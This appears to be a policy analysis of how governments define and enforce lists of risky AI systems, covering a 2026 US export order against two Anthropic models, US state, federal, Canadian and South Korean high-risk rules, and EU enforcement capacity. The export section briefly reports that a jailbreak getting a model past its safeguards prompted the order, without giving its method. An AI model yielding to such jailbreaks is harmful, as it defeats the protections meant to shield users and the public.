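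No designation of a model below the threshold appears to have become public by early December 2026, so it is hard to say how much evidence the Commission would want before using this power or how long a decision would take. A designated model can stay on the market, but its developer takes on the same duties as developers of models above 10^25 FLOP.

### The June 2026 export controls

On 2 June 2026 President Trump signed an executive order that set up a voluntary review of advanced models before release. The review could last up to 30 days, and the order expressly ruled out mandatory licensing, according to Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *License to Model* (2026). Ten days later the US Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to cut off all foreign nationals' access to two of its models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5.

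The department relied on export control law, which covers software and technical data as well as physical goods. According to Lawfare, officials had never before enforced it to control access to an AI model. The Biden administration had briefly put model weights on the control list, but Trump rescinded that rule. The new order went beyond weights and, as Bloomberg Government's *Lutnick's Anthropic Crackdown Claims New Power Over AI Models* (2026) points out, restricted the use of a model even though a user never receives a copy.

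The order concerned only foreigners, but it shut out Americans as well. Anthropic could not reliably check its users' nationality, so it switched both models off for everyone, as Tech Policy Press' *Did the US Government Just Set an AI Export Precedent* recounts.

The reported reason was a jailbreak, a way of getting a model to ignore its safeguards. *Ceasefire, Not Peace Treaty*, a commentary by the law firm Spencer Fane, says other models could reproduce the same problem. If so, a general rule about that weakness would have covered those models too. The government did not publish the order, according to Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"*, so outsiders could not compare its reasons with the evidence.

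The Commerce Department lifted the restrictions in stages. About two weeks after the order, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick let a list of trusted organisations and Anthropic's own foreign employees use Mythos 5 again. Tech Policy Press' *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic's Mythos But Major Questions Remain* quotes his finding that "appropriate safeguards are in place". The department lifted the remaining controls on 30 June, and both models were available again on 1 July.

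According to Stratfor's *From Laissez-Faire to Licensing* (2026), OpenAI confirmed on 26 June that, under government pressure, it would at first release its GPT-5.6 models only to organisations the government had vetted. The executive order still described the review as voluntary, but other developers had good reason to take part after seeing Anthropic lose its two best models for 19 days.

In August the administration moved from naming models to using a capability test. Ramkumar (2026), in *White House AI Guidelines Exempt U.S. Open Models From Government Review*, reported that the review would apply to closed American models with state-of-the-art hacking abilities, measured by benchmarks. His sources expected it to affect OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, but perhaps not Meta. They warned that companies and officials might disagree about what "state-of-the-art" meant.

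Risk does not easily explain the exemption for American open-weight models, which anyone can download. If an open model and a closed one had equal hacking scores, only the closed one would go to the government for testing, even though developers can withdraw only closed models after release. An article on the Japanese news site クラウド Watch, *オープンウエイトは審査対象外 米AI安全審査に残る奇妙な線引き* (2026), calls this a strange place to draw the line. Ramkumar describes the guidelines as an attempt to make AI safe without slowing innovation, which may explain the exemption better.

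By mid-October the administration had still not published the framework. Conner (2026), in *The Many Open Questions*, calls the result a de facto licensing system and says outsiders do not know which models it covers. The nonprofit Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026), which supports regulation of frontier AI, complained in August that the government was regularly preventing releases "based on unspecified criteria".

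### Speed, predictability and pressure

A decision about a named model is the fastest of these methods. On the day of the order, Anthropic announced that it was disabling its models, while SB 53 took almost nine months from introduction to signature. Nine months is too long to wait if a model is already helping people attack hospitals. But once a developer meets a company test, the test covers its next frontier model from the first day, even if no one has noticed that the model is dangerous.

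Companies can plan best around revenue thresholds, because a developer knows in January what it earned last year. It can also estimate the compute for its next model before training, but it has to build the model before it can know whether it meets a capability test. Before June 2026, a developer could hardly have predicted that the government would treat a jailbreak as an export control matter. Small Wars Journal's *America's AI Kill Switch Has No Rules* (2026) summarises the legal scholar Alan Rozenshtein's complaint that no coherent legal framework determines when the government should use its export control power in this way.

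All of the methods are open to pressure, but in different places. Industry lobbied over the state definitions while the bills were in the legislature, where outsiders could at least compare drafts and see which groups had taken sides. When a decision names a single model, the bargaining moves into letters and private meetings. The model's developer also has fewer allies than it would in opposing a threshold, because a threshold that harms one developer usually harms its competitors too.

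Anthropic was already in conflict with the administration. In February Trump had told federal agencies to stop using its models, after the company refused to loosen contract terms against domestic surveillance and autonomous weapons. R Street Institute's *The Fable Fiasco* recounts this history and calls the June order the preclearance regime that the executive order had disclaimed. The dispute does not prove that the June order was retaliation, because the jailbreak could have worried officials no matter who had built the model. Published criteria would have made it easier to tell what motivated the officials.

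The EU's designation power has such criteria and a route for reassessment. These should make it harder to single out a company for political reasons, but they also give the company and its home government more time and grounds to argue against a designation.

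## High-risk lists that were narrowed or dropped in North America and South Korea

Since 2022, Colorado, Texas, California, the US federal government, Canada and South Korea have all drawn up lists of sensitive AI uses, and none of them enforces its first version in full. Most changed the list itself relatively little. Colorado removed one of eight areas, and South Korea removed none. The bigger changes were to how much a system must influence a decision before the law applies, and to what a company must then do.

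### Colorado replaces its law before it starts

The Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 24-205* (2024) covered AI that makes, or is a substantial factor in making, "consequential decisions" about people in eight areas: education, employment, finance, government services, health care, housing, insurance and legal services. A company using such a system had to take reasonable care to protect people from algorithmic discrimination and assess the system's impact every year. If the company discovered that the system had discriminated, it had 90 days to tell the attorney general.

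Governor Jared Polis signed the bill with reservations and asked legislators to "significantly improve" it before it was due to take effect in February 2026, according to National Law Review. Attempts to amend it failed in 2025, according to EPIC's *Colorado Legislature Again Amends Landmark AI Law* (2026), and the legislature postponed the start to 30 June 2026. Elon Musk's xAI then challenged the law in court. *Colorado Enacts Scaled-Back AI Law* (Scace, 2026) reports that a federal court temporarily blocked enforcement on 27 April. Attorney General Phil Weiser had also said he would not enforce the old law while a new one was on its way, according to the law firm Lowenstein Sandler.

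Polis signed the replacement on 14 May 2026. Its sponsor, Senator Robert Rodriguez, had also sponsored the 2024 act. Goodwin's *Colorado Enacts Law Repealing and Replacing Landmark Colorado AI Act* (2026) credits the changes to a bipartisan legislative committee formed amid worries about overregulation. It cites the Trump administration's campaign against state AI laws and the EU's postponement as signs of those worries. EU negotiators agreed on the postponement only a week before Polis signed, so their deal can hardly have prompted the committee, although the Commission had proposed a delay the previous November.

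The table compares the 2024 act with the Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 26-189* (2026).

| | 2024 act | 2026 act |
|---|---|---|
| Areas | Eight | Seven, without legal services |
| Work | Any employment opportunity | Only work that may create an employer-employee relationship |
| Influence on the decision | Assists the decision and could change the outcome | More than a minimal factor, and does affect the outcome |
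| Small firms | Fewer duties for many users with under 50 staff | No exemption |
| Preventing discrimination | Duty of care and yearly impact assessments | Neither |
| After a refusal | Reasons, correction of data, and an appeal to a person if technically feasible | Explanation within 30 days, correction of data, and human review if "commercially reasonable" |
| Start | February 2026, then June 2026 | January 2027 |

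The new law keeps almost all of the listed areas but covers less than the list suggests. Health care is still listed, but hospitals and other organisations subject to the federal health privacy law HIPAA are exempt from most of the act, except when they hire people. As under the 2024 act, many insurers count as compliant if a separate Colorado insurance law applies to them. The new law also excludes fraud prevention, whereas the 2024 act excluded anti-fraud software only if it was not a substantial factor in a consequential decision.

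The biggest loss in Colorado's 2026 act is the duty to prevent discrimination, which DLA Piper's *Colorado pulls back on AI regulation* (2026) also singles out. Discrimination remains illegal under older laws, and the act states that using an automated tool is no excuse. But a rejected applicant sees only their own decision. Finding out that a tool rejects older applicants twice as often as younger ones requires comparing hundreds of decisions, and the act no longer requires the company that holds the records to make that comparison.

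The 2026 act also drops the small-firm exemption, but small firms lose little. The exemption would have spared them a risk management programme, impact assessments and a statement on their website, and the 2026 act requires none of these from anyone. Under either act, a letting agency with three employees would have to tell applicants that software helps decide who gets a flat.

Enforcement will be modest. Only the attorney general can enforce the act. Until 2030, if the attorney general thinks a violation can be fixed, most companies get 60 days to fix it before facing enforcement. The legislature gave the attorney general's department $46,190 for the first year, assuming it would need 0.4 of a full-time employee.

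### How much influence counts

The test in the 2024 act was whether an AI output was "capable of altering the outcome" of a decision. In the 2026 act, the test is whether the output did affect the outcome, which is much harder to establish from outside. The legislature let the attorney general clarify the test by rule, and the dispute over the category moved to that rulemaking. According to the Taiwanese outlet 商傳媒, an August 2026 draft offered a low and a high standard for what counts as more than a minimal factor. Crenshaw (2026), writing for the US Chamber of Commerce in *Comments on the Interim Draft Rules Implementing the Automated Decision-Making Technology Act*, welcomed the department's choice between them in its October draft but wanted the department to go further.

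The October draft presumes that an output mattered if it concerned the applicant, the decision-maker reviewed it, and the decision was consistent with it. Suppose software scores an applicant 38 out of 100, and a letting agent reads the score and refuses the application. The agent's firm would have to rebut the presumption, for example by showing that the agent had independently checked the applicant's pay slips and references.

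Crenshaw objects that this confuses correlation with causation. A careful agent and an accurate program will often agree, so the presumption applies more often as the program improves. That is true, but nobody outside the firm can observe what persuaded the agent, while the firm can keep records of what the agent checked. Without a presumption, the state would have to prove what the agent was thinking, and it has less than half of one full-time position for that work.

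The Chamber also wanted the rules to exclude simple cutoffs set by people, such as rejecting everyone with a credit score under 620, because such tools have no discretion. A cutoff completely controls the outcome, so excluding it from a law about influence would be strange. But an applicant can understand a published cutoff without having an algorithm explained.

The consumer groups EPIC, the Consumer Federation of America and Fairplay asked for stronger rules at the same stage, and an EPIC lawyer testified at the hearing on 26 October. The attorney general has until 1 January 2027, the day the act takes effect, to adopt rules on disclosures and consumers' rights.

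California went further in raising how much influence software must have on a decision to be covered. In November 2024 the California Privacy Protection Agency proposed rules for technology that replaces human decision-making or "substantially facilitates" it. Software that produced a score could therefore be covered even if a person made the final choice. Opponents argued in comments published by the agency that the statute's term "automated decisionmaking" came from European privacy law, where it refers to decisions based solely on automated processing.

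The final rules cover only technology that replaces or "substantially replaces" human decision-making. According to *A view from DC* (Zweifel-Keegan, 2026), software is outside the category if a human reviewer knows how to interpret its output, analyses that output along with other relevant information, and has the authority to change the decision. The agency also dropped several subjects, including insurance, criminal justice and behavioural advertising, but kept finance, housing, education, employment and health care.

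Consider a large landlord, invented for this table, that could use screening software in three ways.

| Use of the software | Colorado, 2024 act | Colorado, 2026 act | California, first draft | California, final rules |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rejects anyone it predicts will miss rent | Covered | Covered | Covered | Covered |
| Scores applicants for a trained manager, who studies the whole file and decides | Covered | Covered if the score affected the decision | Covered if the score was a key factor | Not covered |
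| Puts the documents in each file in order | Not covered | Not covered | Not covered | Not covered |

The disagreement is entirely about the middle row, which probably describes how many firms use such software. Under California's test, a landlord benefits from employing a competent reviewer, which protects applicants if the reviewer does the job. But a manager with 300 files to clear by Friday may analyse very little, and a rejected applicant cannot tell. The European Commission's draft guidelines avoid this problem by classifying software by its purpose, regardless of what a human does with the output.

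### What California's narrowing saved

California is unusual in having estimated the financial effect of the change. The California Privacy Protection Agency (2024) estimated that its planned regulations, which also covered cybersecurity audits and risk assessments, would affect about 52,000 businesses. According to National Law Review, the May 2025 revision was expected to save them about $2.25 billion in the first year, or 64% of the earlier cost. Those figures imply that the first-year cost fell from roughly $3.5 billion to $1.3 billion.

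Staff at California's regulator expected the first-year costs of the rules on automated decisions to fall from $834 million to $143 million. They also estimated that 90% of the businesses originally covered would no longer have to comply. The regulator excluded most of these businesses largely by redefining what it means to replace a human decision, whereas Colorado's legislators removed one area from their list.

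Business groups had argued that even the first estimate was far too low. CalChamber Alert's *Proposed Privacy Regulations Will Hurt Business, Consumers* (2024) presented a rival analysis, in which a 7% rise in the state's output would be worth $400 billion a year by 2036. It concluded that the loss would be tens of billions of dollars a year if the rules discouraged even a small fraction of the use of automated decision-making. That conclusion depends on the growth forecast and on the assumption, which seems doubtful, that having to notify people would stop companies from using the software.

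Governor Newsom and about two dozen legislators also asked for changes. The California Chamber of Commerce was still unhappy with the result, saying in a statement that those requests seemed "to have fallen on deaf ears". That complaint is hard to reconcile with a 90% cut in the number of businesses covered. The agency's cost estimates do not show whether the narrowing was wise, because they include firms' savings but not applicants' losses.

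From January 2027, firms that remain covered must tell people before using the technology and explain on request how it produced its output. In most cases they must also offer either a way to opt out or an appeal to a person who can overturn the decision. Smaller firms are generally outside the rules because California's privacy law applies only above certain thresholds, such as about $28 million in annual revenue or the personal data of 100,000 consumers or households.

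### Texas gives up the category

Representative Giovanni Capriglione introduced the Texas Legislature's *H.B. No. 1709* in December 2024. It followed Colorado's original model, defining a class of high-risk systems and requiring companies to prevent algorithmic discrimination. According to Digital Policy Alert, a different bill with the same title replaced it on 14 March 2025. Governor Greg Abbott signed the replacement in June, and it took effect on 1 January 2026.

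The Texas Legislature's *H.B. No. 149* has no high-risk list for private companies. It instead forbids anyone from developing or deploying AI with certain intentions, such as encouraging people to harm themselves, producing child sexual abuse material or unlawfully discriminating against a protected group. A disparate impact, meaning worse results for one group than for another, is not enough by itself to prove intent to discriminate.

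Suppose a hiring program unintentionally rejects women at twice the rate of men because its developer trained it on the records of a mostly male workforce. The first bill would have required the employer to take reasonable care to prevent this, but the employer has not violated the act's ban on discrimination. The act would apply if the developer had written an email asking for a program that keeps women out, but few developers are likely to leave such evidence.

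An intent test is rarely over-inclusive, because developers of harmless products seldom intend harm. It also covers misuse in areas that Colorado did not list. For example, a companion chatbot designed to push users towards suicide would violate the Texas act even though it makes no decisions about jobs or loans. But the test is severely under-inclusive for biased decisions, the main concern of the original bill, because such bias is often accidental.

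Capriglione told IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, that the choice was between regulating high-risk uses, as Colorado did, and responding to harm from misuse. Shook, Hardy & Bacon's *Texas Legislature Passes Comprehensive AI Bill* calls the result "business friendly". Texas also faced federal pressure when Abbott signed the bill. In his message, printed with Texas Legislature's *H.B. No. 149* (2025), he promised to protect the state's federal funding if Congress barred states from enforcing AI rules. But Texas had dropped the list in March, two months before the proposed federal moratorium became public, so the moratorium does not explain the change.

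### One federal list instead of two

US federal agencies have to follow similar rules when they use AI. In March 2024 President Biden's Office of Management and Budget (OMB) issued a memorandum, M-24-10, with separate lists of "rights-impacting" uses, such as deciding who qualifies for a benefit, and "safety-impacting" uses like controlling a dam. President Trump's OMB replaced the memorandum in April 2025 with M-25-21, which has a single "high-impact" category and different criteria.

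Both memoranda require agencies to test such systems and assess their effects. Both focus on AI whose output is a principal basis for an important decision so, unlike California's change, this one did not raise the level of influence required. Agencies publish inventories of their AI, which let readers compare the categories in practice.

| | First count for 2024 | Later count for 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
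| Uses reported | 1,757 | About 2,133 | 3,611 |
| Share in a risk category | About 13% | About 16% | 12% |
| Number in a risk category | About 230 | About 340 | 445 |

The totals come from Government Executive's *Agencies report over 3,000 AI use cases in 2025* (2026) and ExecutiveGov's *Federal AI Use Cases Surge Past 3,600 as Agencies Scale Adoption*. The federal CIO Council published the 13% share, and FedScoop reported the other two shares. The 2024 numbers in the last row are the totals multiplied by the shares, and the 445 comes directly from AI Analytics' *The Federal AI Use Case Inventory*.

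The share fell, but the number of uses in the category rose by about 30%. If agencies had classified 16% of their uses as risky in 2025, they would have reported about 580 risky uses, 135 more than they did. The whole gap should not be attributed to the new criteria, because OMB also changed how agencies report common commercial tools, and new uses may have been more routine, such as drafting emails.

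Agencies classify their own systems. The Department of Health and Human Services reported one of the largest inventories of AI uses but classified very few as high-impact, which FedScoop found surprising for a public health agency. The FBI classified nine of its 27 law enforcement uses as high-impact, according to MeriTalk. Outsiders cannot tell from the inventory whether the other 18 are harmless or whether the bureau thinks they contribute too little to the final decision to count.

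Agencies can place a use in the category without having applied the safeguards. By December 2024 they had completed impact assessments for more than 80% of the uses then classified as risky, but OMB gave them another year to meet the requirements for 206 uses, according to BABL AI's *Federal Agencies Double AI Use Cases in 2024*. AI Analytics found that, for any given safeguard, about seven in ten agencies gave no information in the 2025 inventory, though they may have applied some safeguards without reporting them.

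### Canada's critics ask for a list

The Canadian government's Artificial Intelligence and Data Act, part of 2022's Bill C-27, would have regulated "high-impact" systems but left Cabinet to define them later by regulation. Fasken (2023) recounts that many stakeholders and members of Parliament asked the government to explain which systems it had in mind.

The Minister of Innovation, Science and Industry (2023) sent a parliamentary committee the full text of his amendments that November. The amendments covered seven classes of system: those used for employment, for access to services, for processing biometric data, for moderating or ranking online content, in health care and emergency services, by courts and administrative bodies, and by police. The fourth class resembles the European Parliament's proposed entry on the recommender systems of large platforms, which was dropped during the EU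 negotiations.

Cabinet would still have had the power to change the list, as Bennett Jones' *Minister of Innovation, Science and Industry of Canada Releases Proposed Amendments* explains. The lawyer Barry Sookman (2023) therefore thought the amendments did little to answer his main criticism, that leaving a bill's key terms to regulation lets the executive take over Parliament's role. The EU's legislators had the same concern when they let the Commission add uses to Annex III but kept the power to add new areas for themselves.

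The bill died in January 2025 with all other unfinished government bills when the prime minister had Parliament prorogued. Canada lost the whole proposed law, including its duties for general-purpose AI. Parliament never voted on the seven classes, so the bill's failure is not evidence that they were too broad. But leaving the list out of the first text had delayed the bill by more than a year, and it might otherwise have been further along when Parliament was prorogued.

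### South Korea keeps the list and holds back the fines

South Korea's AI Basic Act passed in December 2024 and took effect on 22 January 2026. Its list of high-impact areas covers both infrastructure and decisions about people, including energy, drinking water, nuclear facilities, transport, medical devices, hiring, loans and the assessment of school pupils. Stimson Center's *South Korea’s AI Basic Act* notes that a powerful model used in one of these areas may also have to meet separate safety duties for high-performance AI.

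South Korea kept its list but has largely suspended enforcement. The ministry in charge will generally not investigate or fine companies for at least a year, according to the US government's International Trade Administration. Cases of serious harm, such as deaths or human rights violations, are an exception. Park (2026) describes fines of no more than 30 million won, or roughly $20,000, an amount a large bank could easily pay for violations involving its loan software.

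An article published by IAPP argues that the government used its enforcement decree to neutralise the law by delaying its consequences and minimising its reach. It quotes official documents saying the grace period should have an "effect identical to a regulatory moratorium". The ministry describes its approach as "minimum regulation". It runs a help desk where companies can ask whether a product is high-impact, and has published guidelines on the question.

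The best argument for this approach is that officials can learn where the list catches harmless products before they fine anyone. The Korean approach also keeps the duties in force, whereas the EU's delay lets most systems launched in the meantime stay exempt. A company that launches a hiring tool in 2026 has to comply now, at least on paper, and can expect fines later if it does not. But that expectation is weak because "at least a year" sets no end date.

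### Why delay is rarely neutral

Nearly all of these cases involved delay. In Colorado, companies had 21 months to prepare when Polis signed the first act in May 2024. By the time its replacement takes effect, more than 31 months will have passed since the signing without any of the duties applying. The postponement gave legislators time to repair the law, as Polis had asked, but it also gave opponents time to go to court and the federal government time to turn against state regulation.

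Companies that had prepared for the first version lost some of what they invested, so they have a reason to wait the next time a state announces a deadline. The US Chamber of Commerce has asked Colorado for another twelve months after the final rules are published. Law360's *Colo. AI Rules Face Calls For Longer Compliance Window* reports similar requests from technology and banking groups. Weiser's department has offered only to concentrate on "egregious and intentional violations" while companies adapt. Crenshaw points out that such a statement does not bind the state in future cases, and companies would prefer a date they can rely on.

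A delay also prevents regulators from gathering the evidence needed to improve a list. Colorado's legislators based their rewrite of the 2024 act largely on predictions, because they never learned how many useful products it would have burdened or how much discrimination its impact assessments would have uncovered. The 2026 act requires the attorney general to report every year from January 2028 on enforcement actions and on the grace periods offered to companies. Those reports will show how often the state uses the law, but they will include little information about the systems it no longer covers.

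## What lists that are too broad do to enforcement

When a regulator has as few staff as Colorado's, each harmless system on the list takes inspectors' time away from the dangerous ones. A hypothetical example shows how much this can matter and when it stops mattering.

### A regulator with 50 reviews

Suppose a country has 1,000 AI systems, 100 of them dangerous. A narrow list contains 40 systems, of which 30 are dangerous. A broad list contains 500, of which 90 are dangerous. The broad list misses 10 dangerous systems, while the narrow one misses 70. But 82% of the systems on the broad list are harmless, compared with 25% on the narrow one.

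The regulator can review 50 systems a year, picks them at random from the list, and always recognises a dangerous system when it reviews one. With the narrow list, it reviews all 40 entries and finds 30 dangerous systems. With the broad list, which has 500 entries, 90 of them dangerous, it finds about nine. If it could do 500 reviews a year, it would still find 30 with the narrow list but 90 with the broad one. The two lists lead to the same number of finds at about 167 reviews a year.

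| Reviews a year | Narrow list | Broad list, random choice | Broad list, starting with the narrow list's 40 systems |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 30 | 9 | 31 |
| 167 | 30 | 30 | 47 |
| 500 | 30 | 90 | 90 |

The last column assumes that the broad list includes everything on the narrow one and that the regulator checks those 40 systems first. The other 460 entries then don't make its search less effective. So in this model a broad list is worse only if the regulator cannot tell which systems to check first or the law does not let it choose, for example because every listed product needs approval before sale.

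Regulators rarely start with a list of the 40 most suspicious systems, and making one takes effort. Suppose the regulator sends a questionnaire to all 500 providers, and reading an answer takes a twentieth as long as a review. Reading the answers uses half of its capacity. If they flag 80% of the dangerous systems and 10% of the harmless ones, the regulator has 113 flagged systems, 72 of them dangerous, and can expect to find about 16 dangerous systems with its remaining 25 reviews. That is much better than nine, but still about half of what the narrow list achieves. The result also depends on honest answers from the firms that have the most reason to conceal problems.

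The example leaves out what firms do without an inspection. A company that tests its hiring software because the law requires it may find and fix a fault even if no official reads the results. Under the narrow list, the providers of 70 dangerous systems have no duty to test. Self-assessment is therefore a good argument for a longer list, if firms take the duty seriously when an inspection is unlikely.

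### Why higher fines may not make up for fewer checks

Suppose a firm that cares only about money saves €100,000 by ignoring its duties. A fine deters it when the fine multiplied by the chance of detection is at least €100,000. If a regulator reviews 50 systems a year at random from a list of 250, the chance of detection is 20% and the fine has to be at least €500,000. If the list grows to 2,500 systems, the chance falls to 2% and the fine has to be at least €5 million.

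Larger fines could offset a lower chance of detection, but the AI Act caps them at €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover for breaches of most high-risk duties. The higher of the two applies to large companies, and the lower to small and medium-sized ones. A software firm with a turnover of €20 million therefore risks at most €600,000. That is enough to deter it if the chance of detection is 20%. At 2%, the expected fine is €12,000, and the firm would be €88,000 better off breaking the law.

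Besides fining a firm, authorities can order its product off the market, and a customer such as a bank may refuse to buy software without proof of compliance. Inspectors also learn about violations from complaints, which can raise the chance of detection well above what random reviews would give. Complaints help more with a chatbot that insults people than with a hiring tool, because rejected applicants don't know why the tool rejected them.

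### How long the EU's list really is

Before the AI Act, the Commission estimated that 5% to 15% of AI applications would be high-risk. Two later German studies produced higher figures, but neither shows that the estimate was wrong.

The appliedAI Initiative's *Risk Classification of AI Systems from a Practical Perspective* (2023) sorted 106 business uses of AI under the drafts of the Act. The initiative promotes the use of AI in companies and took its examples from public sources.

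| Classification | Systems | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Prohibited | 1 | 1% |
| High-risk | 19 | 18% |
| Low-risk | 44 | 42% |
| Unclear | 42 | 40% |

The high-risk share could therefore have been anything from 18% to 58%. Human resources accounted for nine of the 19 high-risk systems, while 13 of the 14 marketing and sales systems were low-risk. Many of the unclear cases depended on the meaning of a few words. For instance, the reviewers could not tell whether software that detects money laundering works "on behalf of" the police when the law obliges a bank to use it. They also did not know whether a safety-critical AI system still counts as a safety component if a backup would prevent harm when the system fails.

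appliedAI expected companies to treat doubtful systems as high-risk to be safe, whereas officials it spoke to thought most of them would turn out to be low-risk. The gap matters to an inspector. Suppose a country has 10,000 AI systems and can review 100 a year. If 5% are high-risk, the chance of a review is 20%. If 58% are, it falls to 1.7%.

The top of that range is probably too high for the Act as adopted. According to the notes to the appliedAI Institute for Europe's *Risk Classification Database*, the 2023 analysis did not consider the exemptions in Article 6(3), which were not yet law. The sample also comes mostly from industry and is skewed towards Germany. The Commission's draft guidelines have since addressed some of the doubtful cases, including a version of the money-laundering case.

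A larger study, the appliedAI Institute for Europe's *Risky Business or Safe Bets?*, covered 628 German AI start-ups and 2,451 uses of their products. A language model classified the uses from the companies' websites, and people with legal expertise checked the results. They could not classify 69 of the start-ups, and counted 142 of the other 559 (25.4%) as high-risk. The institute concludes that the Commission's estimate "does not apply to German AI startups" and wants officials to revisit it.

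But the two figures measure different things. The Commission estimated a share of applications, while the institute classified each company by its riskiest product. The start-ups had about four uses each. If each use independently had a 7% chance of being high-risk, about 25% of companies with four uses would have at least one high-risk use (1 − 0.93^4 ≈ 0.25). A share of 7% is well within the Commission's range. One company's products tend to resemble each other, so the true share of high-risk uses is probably higher than 7%, but it could still be below 15%. The study also ignored the Article 6(3) exemptions, which makes its figure too high by an unknown amount.

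Neither study measures over-inclusion, because neither counts how many of the high-risk systems were dangerous. Nine out of ten hiring and staffing tools may be on the list because that many can seriously damage someone's career.

According to the appliedAI Institute for Europe, software that plans shifts from the expected number of customers may be low-risk, but can become high-risk if it uses employees' characteristics. Predictive maintenance may be low-risk in a factory and high-risk in a wind turbine. A company's website often does not reveal which of these it sells. An authority looking for unregistered high-risk systems would face the same problem, and would have to spend some of its time working out which systems are on the list before it could inspect any.

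Lists that are too broad also cost companies money. Research for the Commission's impact assessment, which the institute quotes, estimated that a company with 50 employees would pay €216,000 to €319,000 in the first year to set up and maintain compliance for one product. If the product is harmless, most of that sum brings the public very little benefit. The expense also gives the company a reason to lobby for a delay or a shorter list, including for the dangerous products listed alongside its own.

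### What the EU has to enforce it with

The Act required member states to designate their national authorities by 2 August 2025, and many missed the date. The European standards organisations also missed the Commission's original deadline of April 2025 for delivering the technical standards. A company that follows an official standard can presume it meets the corresponding requirement, and an inspector can check the product against the same text. Without a standard, each inspector has to decide what an "appropriate level of accuracy" means for a program that scores job applicants.

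Late standards would be a problem with a list of any length. If they doubled the time each review took, the regulator in the example could do only 25 reviews. It would find about 19 dangerous systems instead of 30 with the narrow list, and four or five instead of nine with the broad list. The delays of 2025 therefore show that the EU was unprepared, not that Annex III is too long.

The Act reduces the burden on officials by having providers assess their own compliance before they sell, for nearly all Annex III uses apart from some biometric systems. A longer list therefore does not create a queue for approval. Registration also gives authorities an easy way to learn which providers exist, although it misses firms that wrongly place themselves outside the list.

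Some of the paperwork will still reach the authorities. From December 2027, certain organisations that use Annex III systems, such as public bodies, must assess the systems' effect on fundamental rights and notify the national authority of the results. Uuk reports that the Commission has published a draft form for this, is collecting comments until 15 January 2027, and plans to turn the form into an automated tool. A standard form could make sorting easier, because an authority could search thousands of assessments for, say, every system that ranks benefit claimants. The *Digital Omnibus on AI* will also let small companies use a simplified form for their technical documents, which saves them time but may give inspectors less information.

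By contrast, the rules for general-purpose models apply to far fewer cases. The AI Office, the part of the Commission that enforces them, had more than 125 staff in 2025, though many of them worked on other tasks. About 30 models had passed the compute threshold by that spring. This ratio of staff to models is far higher than a national authority could expect. According to Uuk, the open letter of November 2026 still called for more capacity to check what developers declare, including their test results. A short list allows a regulator to look at every case, but the regulator also needs people and equipment to check whether a developer's answers are true.

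### The queue for medical devices

The EU has already tried putting many more products through outside assessment. It divides medical devices into classes, from class I for simple products such as bandages to class III for the riskiest, such as heart valves. Most class I manufacturers certify their own products. In the higher classes, a notified body has to check the device or the manufacturer's quality system first.

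A 2017 regulation moved many products into higher classes. Software that informs a diagnosis or treatment had often been in class I, and the regulation put it in class IIa or above. A companion regulation on laboratory tests went much further. The Commission estimated that it would raise the share of tests needing a notified body from about 8% to about 80%.

The notified bodies could not keep up with applications for certificates under the new device rules. By October 2022 manufacturers had submitted 8,120 applications, and only 1,990 certificates had been issued. Thousands of older certificates were due to expire by May 2024, and hospitals feared that products they relied on would disappear.

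Legislators responded by repeatedly extending deadlines. They had already moved the start of the device rules from May 2020 to May 2021 because of the pandemic. In March 2023 they moved the deadline for manufacturers of older devices from May 2024 to the end of 2027 or 2028, depending on the device's class. They extended the deadlines for laboratory tests in 2022 and again in 2024.

The larger number of products needing assessment was only part of the reason for the backlog. The regulation also required manufacturers to have existing devices certified again and to supply more clinical evidence. Fewer organisations were available to do this work, because notified bodies had to apply for new authorisation and only 36 had received it for medical devices by late 2022. The EU might have had a backlog even if it had left every device in its old class, though probably a smaller one.

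The extensions also applied to the products that most needed checking. The EU began the reform after a French company sold breast implants filled with industrial silicone, but manufacturers of existing high-risk implants can now rely on their old certificates until the end of 2027 if they meet certain conditions. The regulator in the invented example could have started with the most suspicious systems, but a notified body works through applications from paying clients, so it has less freedom to put the dangerous devices first.

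AI in medical devices depends on the same organisations. A diagnostic program that moved from class I to class IIa now needs a notified body, which can also make its AI high-risk under the AI Act. The *Digital Omnibus on AI* is meant to avoid a second queue. Where the product law permits, an organisation can apply once to become a notified body under both laws, and a body authorised under a product law can check the AI requirements as part of its normal assessment. This should reduce duplicated paperwork, but notified bodies without staff who understand machine learning will still have to hire them.

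### More companies under Europe's cybersecurity rules

The EU's NIS2 directive brought more organisations under supervision without requiring any approvals in advance. Germany's national cybersecurity agency expected the number of organisations it supervises to rise from about 4,500 to about 29,500. With no increase in staff, a regulator would inspect each organisation less than a sixth as often.

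The directive deals with this by dividing the organisations into two groups. Authorities can inspect "essential" entities, such as large electricity companies, at any time. They supervise "important" entities, such as many food manufacturers, only when they have an indication of a violation. This resembles the last column of the table, since the extra companies have duties but do not take inspectors away from the power grid. But an "important" company with poor security may never hear from the authority if it has no incidents.

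Governments were slow to put the directive into national law. In November 2024, a month after the deadline, the Commission opened proceedings against 23 of the 27 member states. The size of the list may have contributed to the delay, but EU countries often miss such deadlines for other reasons, including elections and disputes over which ministry should be in charge.

### America's 316,000 companies

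The United States still has no final rule under CIRCIA, its March 2022 law on reporting cyber incidents. CISA's proposed rule, *Cyber Incident Reporting for Critical Infrastructure Act (CIRCIA) Reporting Requirements* (2024), would require the roughly 316,000 organisations it covers to report a serious incident within 72 hours and a ransom payment within 24 hours.

CRN's *Nearly 311,000 ‘Small Entities’ Covered By Proposed Cyberattack Reporting Rules* reports that nearly all of these organisations, 310,855 of them, count as small. They can be covered because several of the sector tests apply regardless of size. Defence contractors are the largest group that a sector test brings in. There are 72,000 of them, almost a quarter of the total, and they already report incidents to the Department of Defense, according to Poireault (2026) in *Critical Infrastructure Braces for New Cyber Reporting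 Rules*. CISA proposed to accept a report made to another agency instead of one made to CISA, but only where the two agencies had an agreement.

The agency expected far fewer reports than the number of companies might suggest.

| CISA's estimate for 2023 to 2033 | |
|---|---|
| Covered organisations | 316,244 |
| Reports | 210,525 |
| Cost to industry | $1.4 billion |
| Cost to the federal government | $1.2 billion |

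According to SecurityWeek, about 25,000 reports a year were expected once the rule applied. An average company would file one about every 13 years. The largest cost to industry would be reading the rule and working out what it requires, which even a company that is never hacked has to do. The total industry cost averages about $4,400 per covered organisation over the whole period.

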